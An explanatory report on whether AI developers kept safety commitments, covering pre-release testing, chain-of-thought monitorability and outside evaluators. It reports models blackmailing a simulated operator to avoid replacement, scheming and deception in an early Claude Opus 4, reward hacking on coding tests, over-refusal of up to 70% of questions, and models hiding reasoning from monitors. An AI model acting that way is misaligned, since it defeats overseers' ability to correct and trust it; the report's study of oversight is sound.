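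The British institute, AISI, gave a more positive account in 2024, writing that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since Bletchley. Both accounts may be partly true, since companies keep unreleased models secret and a reporter could easily miss a test. A committee of MPs concluded that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access and publish the company's reasons.

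Government access to models before release then improved. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. That August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by December the two governments had jointly tested o1 before launch. The Bletchley summit probably contributed to this, because the British and American governments both announced their institutes around that time, and companies could hardly have arranged such tests without them. But the improvement resulted as much from what the governments did at Bletchley as from what the companies promised there.

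Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements with the US centre in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do without them. NIST's announcement does not list the models, so readers cannot match the evaluations to particular launches. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a British parliamentarian asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access as Google had for Gemini 3. A minister replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on testing.

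Developers can also stop giving access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving the UK institute early access, although comparable American organisations got it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no public reason. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent". TNW suggested that the next launch would show whether this was a one-off or a new policy. So far it looks like a one-off, since the UK institute has reported testing a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But the episode showed that Anthropic could stop cooperating at any time without breaking a published promise.

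### The American review window

The United States has since tried to make early access more regular without making it compulsory. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. It works roughly as follows:

1. The government develops a classified test of a model's hacking abilities.
2. A developer may ask whether its new model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides.
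3. If it is, the developer may give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".

The 30 days are a maximum, and a company can release its model before the evaluators have finished. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government has no veto over a launch. The order's provisions also cannot be used to create a mandatory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

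On 4 August the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed at the White House to the resulting framework, which the administration did not publish. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), it reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A source familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also reportedly limits how far a company's own staff can use a model during the review, which would address the risk from internal use that most promises about launches don't cover.

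Critics disagreed about what was wrong with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook that only the companies could read would not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to what he called a "de facto licensing regime". His worry has some basis, because the government has other ways to press a company that declines the voluntary review. In the same month as the order, the government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which cut off their foreign users. A developer that depends on federal contracts might also find it hard to refuse.

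For anyone checking whether companies kept their word, the framework's secrecy matters more than the lack of a veto. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. If the public doesn't know which models qualify, it can't tell whether a company that launched without a review broke its word or had no reason to ask for one.

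### What a card can prove

A model card shows that a company reported a test. If a named evaluator confirms the test, it almost certainly happened. But the company usually publishes the card after deciding to launch, so the card rarely shows whether a worse result would have changed that decision.

Model cards also leave out the models for which testing mattered most, the ones shelved because of the results. Suppose Halden AI tests ten models and shelves two because of what it finds, while Orrin builds eight, gets results similar to those for Halden's other eight, and would have launched them all whatever the tests found. Both publish eight reassuring cards, so the public can't tell from the cards which developer acts on its tests. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is known from the company's statements and press reports, but it would not appear in a table of launches.

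Tests changed a launch in a few documented cases. The best example is Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. After testing the model, Anthropic could not rule out that it would give real help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, so the company launched it under a stricter level of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights. Apollo Research had tested an early version and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic had noticed similar problems itself and reported that the final model was much improved.

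OpenAI similarly added safeguards to GPT-5 because it treated the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity. In each of these cases, the company's own framework set out what a worrying result would require, which makes it more believable that the result led to the safeguards.

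It is harder to find a government test that changed a launch. In April 2026 the UK institute found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic has restricted Mythos to approved partners, but there is no public evidence that the British result influenced that decision. Outsiders could judge such cases much better if model cards included the date of each outside test, the version tested and what the company changed as a result.

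## Papers written together: did the laboratories act on them?

Some of what developers now report in their model cards originated in research papers that employees of rival laboratories wrote together. These papers don't commit the companies to anything. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, for example, Korbak and colleagues say on the first page that they speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers. OpenAI would break no promise by ignoring their advice, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is a co-author.

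A paper can change what companies do by giving them a method they lacked or a common name for a problem. Citations are the easiest evidence of this to find, but the weakest, since a researcher may cite a paper and have done the same work without it. It is stronger evidence if rival companies adopt the method, and stronger still if they publish results from it with each new model, because that takes staff time and may embarrass them. Even then, someone else might have had the same idea a year later without the paper.

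### Five problems from 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues described five kinds of accident, using a cleaning robot as their example. All five have since led to research, but not to the same extent:

| Problem | The cleaning robot | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | OpenAI tests its models for destructive actions |
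| Reward hacking | Disables its own camera because it earns rewards for seeing no mess | Developers routinely test coding models for it |
| Scalable oversight | Can't ask its owner about every object before throwing it away | A large research field, including learning from human feedback |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Test environments from DeepMind (2017) and OpenAI (2019), but less attention since |
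| Distributional shift | Learns to clean offices, then works in a factory | OpenAI checks whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training |

The best early evidence of influence comes from DeepMind, which had no author on the paper. In November 2017 its researchers published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small computer games that tested for several of the same problems. They showed that two leading learning algorithms handled these problems badly.

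Reward hacking is now the most familiar of the five. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a model being trained to make programming tests pass had found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all its training environments. "Scalable oversight", a phrase from the 2016 paper, is also still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses it in explaining why a model's written reasoning is worth preserving.

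Developers would have had to deal with reward hacking anyway, because a model that cheats to pass tests is a poor programming tool. Safe exploration matters most for machines that learn by trial and error in the physical world, and it received less attention once the industry turned to language models. So commercial need probably determined which problems became routine tests, and the paper gave researchers names for them and an earlier start. In some of the later work, the authors were also acting on their own ideas. Amodei and Chris Olah, for example, later co-founded Anthropic.

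### Learning from human preferences

A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for one of the five problems, scalable oversight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) deals with goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula, such as a good backflip. It works like this:

1. A simulated robot tries things out, and a person watches pairs of clips a second or two long.
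2. The person picks the clip in each pair that looks closer to the goal.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices.
4. The robot practises to earn a high score from the reward model, and the person judges some of the new clips.

The reward model gives each clip a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer the first:

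$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the predicted chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match what people chose. The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI then applied the method to language. By January 2022 it had used human preferences to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, released that November. Anthropic and DeepMind also trained chatbots with it in 2022, and Meta, which had no author on the paper, followed in 2023. No other joint publication has had such a clear effect on the developers' products.

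The motive for the work was largely safety, but the rest of the industry had a strong commercial reason to copy the method. It made models more helpful as well as less offensive, and customers pay for helpfulness. It also rewards whatever pleases the judges, which isn't always true or safe. In one early experiment, a robot hand learned to look as if it had grasped an object when it hadn't. A method that made models safer but less useful would better test the developers' concern for safety, and none has spread in this way.

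Critics say the method sped up the race by making chatbots worth selling. Christiano, the paper's first author, has argued that the acceleration was small because other training methods could have made the models almost as useful. If he is right, the paper also mattered less to the products, since the companies would have found another way to build them.

### The 2022 recommendations on deployment

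In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly published *Best Practices For Deploying Language Models*, which falls between a paper and a pledge. They called it a "preliminary set of best practices" for any organisation that develops or deploys large language models. The recommendations fall under three headings: prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm, and work with the people affected.

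The text could do little to change its authors' conduct, because it largely described what they already did. According to AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models*, the companies based the principles on their experience of providing models through an API, which lets customers use a model on the provider's own servers.

**Misuse.** The three companies recommended publishing rules for users and enforcing them, for example by monitoring traffic and approving applications before launch. All have published rules. In March 2023, nine months after recommending pre-launch approval, OpenAI stopped reviewing customers' applications before launch and said that better automated monitoring had made this possible. That may be true, since reviewing applications by hand would have been slow once thousands of companies wanted access.

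In March 2024, Cohere and AI21 also released models that anyone can download, and OpenAI did the same in August 2025. Part of the advice on enforcement can't apply to these models, although the three companies had hoped the principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy".

**Unintentional harm.** OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 also recommended in 2022 that developers evaluate models thoroughly and document their weaknesses. OpenAI has done this for most of its major models, though not for GPT-4.1. AI21 became much more transparent in 2024 and Cohere published a safety framework in 2025, but Stanford's direct questions and the Seoul deadline explain those changes better than the 2022 recommendations do.

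**Working with others.** The recommendations included disclosing lessons about misuse and showing respect to everyone who works on the models, including people who review their output. Since 2024, OpenAI has regularly published reports on accounts it banned for misuse. In January 2023, TIME reported that a contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label disturbing text for OpenAI. That work ended before the recommendations came out in June 2022, so it didn't breach them, but it shows why the recommendation about respect was needed.

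The companies' record is therefore mixed, and little of what they did well can be traced to the text. They said they expected the recommendations to change significantly over time. Later pledges with far more signatories soon covered many of the same topics.

### What the 2025 paper asked for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, contains much more specific requests to developers, aimed at protecting a safety method that they had acquired largely by luck.

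In this method, a second AI system, the monitor, reads a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and flags signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this may work, which they call necessity and propensity. Necessity comes from the usual design of language models, which passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text produced. A long calculation therefore has to go through the written text, much as a person needs paper for long division. Propensity means that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. It is less reliable than necessity because a change in training can weaken it.

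They asked frontier developers to do three things:

1. **Measure.** Develop tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, and agree on common standards for them.
2. **Report.** Publish the results in system cards, with the methods and their limitations, for as long as the tests are useful.
3. **Decide.** Weigh the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The third request leaves developers a lot of freedom. If the reasoning becomes less informative during training, they "might prefer" an earlier version of the model. They might also accept a small loss of information if the training that caused it made the model much better behaved. The only firm part is that developers should explain in the system card any decision to adopt a design with less readable reasoning.

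### What the system cards now contain

OpenAI acted on the first request within five months. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests in December 2025. The following April, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the data for others to use.

In these tests, a model carries out a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did, such as whether it cheated. The monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores 0.

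OpenAI runs the test with monitors that are given only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. If the invented monitor above catches only 50% of the cheating from the actions alone, its score falls to 0.45. The difference of 0.27 is the uplift, which measures how much reading the reasoning adds.

In March 2026 OpenAI became the first developer to report uplift in the system card of a standard release, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Davies and Bearman, in the November 2026 version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what the three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October. They looked for five kinds of information:

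| What they looked for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the full reasoning, and details of the model's design | Partial: says it would "generally seek" to share design details that matter for risk | Partial: gave Apollo Research access to GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for two days | Partial: says it may grant access |
| Is the reasoning readable? | Partial | Partial | Partial: uses the 0–4 scale that Davies and Bearman recommend |
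| Does it reflect how the model reached its answer? | Partial: scores from an automated audit | Partial | Partial: separate research papers, not safety reports |
| Does the monitor catch harmful behaviour? | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Uplift | Full | Full | Full |

All three laboratories therefore publish the kind of measurements their employees called for in 2025, but the standards are still missing. Each company chooses its own tests and defines its terms differently, so readers can't tell whether Claude's reasoning is more informative than Gemini's. The audit doesn't cover Meta or Amazon, whose employees also helped write the 2025 paper.

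OpenAI would probably have done this without the joint paper. It was already using monitors to catch cheating in March 2025, four months before the paper came out, and Bowen Baker, the first author of that earlier research, was also a senior author of the joint paper. There is a stronger case that the paper influenced Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which now report uplift too. But they may simply have copied OpenAI's system card, and their own researchers were already studying the subject.

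The paper's influence on research is easier to see. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) builds on it with measures of readability and completeness that require only a prompt and a capable language model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines another question the paper raised, how training makes reasoning less informative.

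### Reasoning exposed to training by mistake

One of the dangers in the paper is that training may reward a model for how its reasoning looks. The model can then learn to write reasoning that looks good and reveals less. Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted that this kind of exposure happened when they hadn't intended it:

| Company | Models | What went wrong | How much training it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
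| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Technical error, mostly near the end of training | Less than 0.01% of samples |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | A separate technical error | About 8% of episodes |
| OpenAI | Several, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | AI graders could see the reasoning | 1.5% of attempts, for GPT-5.4 Thinking |

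Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed both companies' accounts. Two of its staff had co-written the 2025 paper, so it was not a neutral judge of how much the subject matters. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimated that a few hours' work would have revealed the largest error, and that a process to prevent most such errors would have taken one person about two weeks.

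The arithmetic supports the first estimate. If 8% of training episodes are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains no faulty ones is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. Checking a sample of that size would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error in Opus 4.6.

None of these errors broke a promise. Opus 4 came out before the paper, which asked developers only to consider the effect of such training, not to ban it. But a developer can't consider the effect of training it doesn't know is happening. Redwood Research also pointed out that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the model's reasoning, which may explain why protecting that reasoning was not a priority. Not making it a priority departed from the paper's advice, which five Anthropic employees had signed as authors.

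OpenAI found its own errors after it built an automatic detection system and used it to check earlier training. It then looked for damage and found that the models' monitorability scores had stayed about the same through the affected stages. When OpenAI repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, the score again did not change.

OpenAI also showed Redwood Research a draft and added information Redwood had asked for. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI and said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. The remaining worry was an effect too rare for the tests to detect. For example, a model might have stopped mentioning a bad motive it had previously mentioned once in a thousand attempts.

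These admissions are better evidence than a favourable test result that the companies took the problem seriously, because outsiders would probably never have discovered the errors. They also show how little readers can learn about training from a system card. Neither review mentions a similar admission by Google DeepMind, which may have made no such mistake or may not have found or disclosed one.

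### GPT-6 Astra and the third request

The hardest test of the paper came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, this is mainly because Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning. Most of the gap disappears when it writes at greater length.

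Astra can also solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve mathematical problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. This weakens the more dependable of the two reasons that Korbak and colleagues gave for trusting the method. Astra was also much better at controlling what its reasoning contained. Six months earlier, OpenAI had called it good news that leading models were bad at this.

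OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety and security limits. It also extended its monitoring, which covers both actions and reasoning, to customers' use of the model with tools. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the paper asking developers to report this.

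OpenAI did report it, in far more detail than the paper required, and explained its decision, so it arguably met the third request as written. But the paper suggested that a developer might go back to an earlier version if reasoning became less informative during training. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning had grown during training, yet it didn't mention that option in its stated reasons for the release.

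People disagree about whether OpenAI was open enough about Astra's design. Press reports suggested that Astra has a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI said it was quite confident that design changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but outsiders can't check that without details of the design.

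Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough. OpenAI's disclosure drew critical press coverage and questions from a US senator, but the model stayed on sale. Both authors think most developers value readable reasoning but may hesitate to make sacrifices for it unless they know their rivals will too. This is the assurance game again, and common measurements would help because they would let each company see what the others were doing.

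### Why it is getting harder

Astra is one of several such cases. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its reasoning is still readable and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models.

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues offered an explanation in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that predict text better after the first stage of training can also do more without written reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Later training, and training on text written by other models, can give models more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's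 first author, was at the UK institute when it appeared and later helped with this research while at OpenAI.

If they are right, avoiding mistakes isn't enough to preserve monitorability. A developer may also have to give up some capability, which would make the paper's advice much harder to follow than it looked in 2025.

The UK institute's reports show how quickly the outlook changed. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to examine how AI systems "may become harder" to audit and monitor. The institute's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

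There is some evidence that the decline can be slowed. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained models to write informative reasoning, and monitors then did better across several settings, including with models whose reasoning had already become less informative. The researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement would remain after further training.

Some of the paper's authors now want more than voluntary reporting. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have called for commitments, or possibly regulation, to preserve designs with readable reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wants developers to report how much computation each model can do without readable steps, and to have outsiders verify the figure.

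OpenAI has made one promise of its own. It wrote in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This promise goes further than anything in the 2025 paper because it could stop a release. But OpenAI didn't specify the limit in the card, so outsiders could not tell from the card whether a later model had crossed it.

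## Joint action: shared testing, shared warnings and a shared standards body

A developer gives up very little when its researchers write a paper with a rival's. It gives up more when it funds a joint organisation, delays a launch so that outsiders can test the model, or warns a competitor about a weakness it has found. Giving up money, time or secrets is a costly signal, so it is better evidence of coordination than words, especially when a careless company would have to give up more than a careful one.

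Suppose Halden AI and Orrin are each deciding whether to admit outside evaluators. This would cost either company $20 million in staff time and earn it trust from customers and regulators worth $100 million. A public report of serious neglect would cost $200 million. The chance that the evaluators find such neglect is 5% at Halden, which is careful, and 60% at Orrin, which is not. Admitting them would therefore cost Halden $30 million on average and Orrin $140 million, so only Halden would gain more than it loses from the $100 million benefit.

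If each company can suppress half of the bad findings, Orrin's average cost falls to $80 million, so it admits the evaluators too, and the public can no longer tell the two companies apart. An evaluator's right to publish therefore matters as much as its access.

### From the Partnership on AI to the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to develop good practice together with academics and campaigners. It helped launch a public database of AI incidents and published guidance on AI-made media and on releasing large models. Members did not have to follow the guidance. One member, the digital rights group Access Now, left in October 2020 and said it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes.

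The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is narrower, since only companies that build frontier models can join. In October 2023 it appointed Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution as executive director. Its members and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a fund for independent safety research. That isn't the Forum's whole budget, because the members also pay for a small staff, but the nuclear operators' institute started with more than $40 million a year in today's money. Companies this rich could afford $10 million whether or not they took the work seriously.

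The Forum has mostly produced technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for biological risks. Its most demanding step came in March 2025, when it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws that someone could exploit in a frontier model
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

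This was 20 months after the first White House signatories promised to share such information. The Forum doesn't publish the warnings, so outsiders can't count them or tell whether any led a company to change a model.

The best-known example concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copied their models this way. The companies have a safety reason to do so, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, and an obvious commercial reason, because a cheap copy takes customers from all three. The example shows that they can exchange warnings when they have a common opponent, but it is weak evidence of whether one of them would report a dangerous flaw in its own product to a rival that might use the news to win customers.

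### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise "first-of-its-kind".

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
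| **Subjects** | Flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse, sabotage of oversight | Priority of instructions, resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get round safeguards), invented facts, scheming |
| **Better results** | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better | Claude was good at putting the developer's instructions before a user's |
| **Worse results** | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with dangerous requests | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3, and refused up to 70% of questions in tests for invented facts |

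Anthropic also found that every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being replaced. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that it compared findings because there are too many ways to design such scenarios for one research team to explore them all.

Anthropic reported that an OpenAI model had done better than its own on some safety tests, and OpenAI published results in which its models invented facts more often than Claude did. The exercise also filled a gap in the public record. OpenAI had launched GPT-4.1 in April without a model card, and four months later Anthropic's report described how readily the model helped with misuse.

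But the models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their launch, and neither company had to reveal an unreleased product. The companies also had limited trust in each other. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI staff had broken its ban on using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

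Neither company appears to have published a second round. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed a much larger arrangement, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" would let rivals test their models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

A neutral evaluator can do much of the same work without showing one company's secrets to another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. The four companies revealed more confidential information to METR than OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed to each other in the 2025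 exchange. They gave METR this access months before any of their leaders called for a slower pace.

### Evaluators inside the company

When Dario Amodei made that call on 12 September 2026, he immediately committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

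Within five weeks, Anthropic said it had begun to give such access to a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 15 October 2026). OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had tested OpenAI's models for years. The others were Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

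| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Accenture with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| **Scope** | Internal tools and systems, with company equipment and workspace | A separate agreed scope for each |
| **Publication** | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
| **Company's control** | Can require some redactions, which METR may disclose | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

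Anthropic's terms for METR look broader, because employee-like access lets evaluators come across things they didn't know to ask about. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, which makes it harder for one friendly evaluator to set the tone. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

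The first results came on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing that disagreement, which suggests that the lack of a veto matters in practice.

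Readers could see much less of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In terms of the Halden example, Anthropic suppressed evidence rather than verdicts. That is much less damaging, but the public has to take METR's word for what the hidden evidence shows.

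METR's independence therefore matters a great deal, and some critics doubt it. Before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude people with such ties. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator could meet those conditions and still be reluctant to embarrass friends.

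The point about authority is harder to answer. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. Someone also has to set standards, report failed checks and make companies fix what the evaluators find. OpenAI has backed a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. This requirement would prevent a company from ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient and would put the same burden on OpenAI's rivals.

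The September promise probably made METR's access to Anthropic come sooner and go further, but that access was already growing. Anthropic cited both Amodei's commitment and the White House accord when it announced the arrangement, an unusually direct link between a statement and an act. According to METR, however, it had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. For an earlier review, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had seen five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

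OpenAI had also used outside testers before. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Altman's promise may have replaced visits before each launch with more continuous testing. But the White House accord, which OpenAI signed 17 days after Amodei's essay, also called for outside assessment, so it's unclear which of the two mattered more.

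Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot early in the year, but since then neither they nor xAI appear to have announced employee-like access. It will be clear by the White House deadline at the end of December whether they hire auditors, but an auditor can do its job with much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

### The planned standards body

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under terms that each company negotiated for itself. A shared standards body could set the same terms for everyone. On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

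Hassabis had spent months briefing rivals, the Trump administration and European officials, and hoped the body could start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, while Altman and Musk each called it thoughtful. Amodei preferred a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

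The government then dropped its part in the plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. By late September the three companies were planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

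| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Reported plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government oversight** | Federal | None |
| **Testing** | The body tests models for up to 30 days before release | It supports outside testing; the working group is still debating whether it should run tests itself |
| **Compulsion** | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | No enforcement powers set out |
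| **Slowing development** | The body could coordinate a slowdown | Not among the reported functions |
| **Other work** | Benchmarks that define a frontier model, encouragement of good practice | Rules for reporting incidents, qualifications for auditors, practical standards based on earlier voluntary promises |

The last item in the table could be the most useful, because a common standard for incident reports, for example, would let outsiders compare companies. The talks began before the September calls for a slower pace. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that they had been going on for several weeks. The three companies had therefore started some of this work before the calls made it good publicity.

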